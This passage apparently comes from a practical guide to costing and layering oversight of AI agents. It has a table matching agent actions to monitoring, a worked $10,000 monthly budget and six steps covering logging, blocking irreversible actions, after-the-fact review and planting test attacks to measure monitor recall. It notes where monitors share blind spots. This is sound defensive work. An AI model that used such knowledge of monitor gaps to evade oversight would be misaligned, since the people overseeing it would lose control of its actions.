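| Action | Stakes | Can someone undo it? | Suggested monitoring |
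|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents in a test environment | Low | Yes | Log and occasional sampled review |
| Sending a meeting invitation | Low | No | Fixed rule that limits who can receive it |
| Opening a private folder to outsiders | High | Mostly, if someone responds quickly | After-the-fact check with a 30-minute response |
| Deleting production data or paying a new supplier | High | Often not | Blocking check, then a person's approval |

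Partnership on AI also recommends layering controls before actions, during execution and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. The studies of correlated errors suggest that running checks at different times isn't enough. If the same model runs with the same instructions at all three points, the company pays for three checks that may all miss the same cases.

### Spending $10,000 a month

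Suppose the example company has $10,000 a month for monitoring and related controls. The table shows one way to spend it. Each row reflects the earlier purchases, and the log's value also reflects the blocking check. The after-the-fact check catches half of what the blocking check misses.

| Purchase | Monthly cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | $980 | $100,000 |
| Action log | $570 | Up to $7,500 |
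| Blocking check | $3,005 | $80,000 |
| After-the-fact check | $3,050 | $4,000 |
| Sampled review of 100 sessions | $2,000 | Almost none directly |
| About 400 one-minute approvals | $395 | Depends on the actions chosen |

The after-the-fact check now adds less than $1,000 a month in net value, because only five harmful calls remain for it to find. Part of the reason to keep it is that the blocking check's recall may be overestimated. If the true recall were 60% instead of 80%, the after-the-fact check would add about $5,000 a month.

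Another company would get different figures, but it could follow the same steps:

1. **Estimate the harms.** List the actions that could do damage, with a low and a high estimate of how often each goes wrong and what it costs. Record how quickly the damage becomes permanent. Keep possible disasters on a separate list with a minimum recall for each.

2. **Remove needless permissions.** Look at which tools and data the agents have actually used and withdraw the rest, starting with whatever could do the most damage. Give temporary access for exceptions and set it to expire.

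3. **Log everything that remains.** Set up the log, out of the agents' reach, before buying an after-the-fact check or starting sampled review.

4. **Block the irreversible.** Use fixed rules where a program can decide, and a model for the rest. Keep human approvals for the few actions that could cause enormous losses. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

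5. **Review the rest after the fact.** Give this check information that the blocking check lacks, such as tool results and the agent's reasoning. Before renewing the contract, count how many of the blocking check's misses it has caught, not how many harmful sessions it flags in total.

6. **Sample to recalibrate.** Have people read some random sessions and some that rank as risky, and plant known attacks to measure what each monitor and reviewer misses. Put the results back into the calculation every few months, and whenever the agent, its model or its permissions change. If a mechanism no longer prevents more loss than it costs at any plausible base rate, spend the money on something else.
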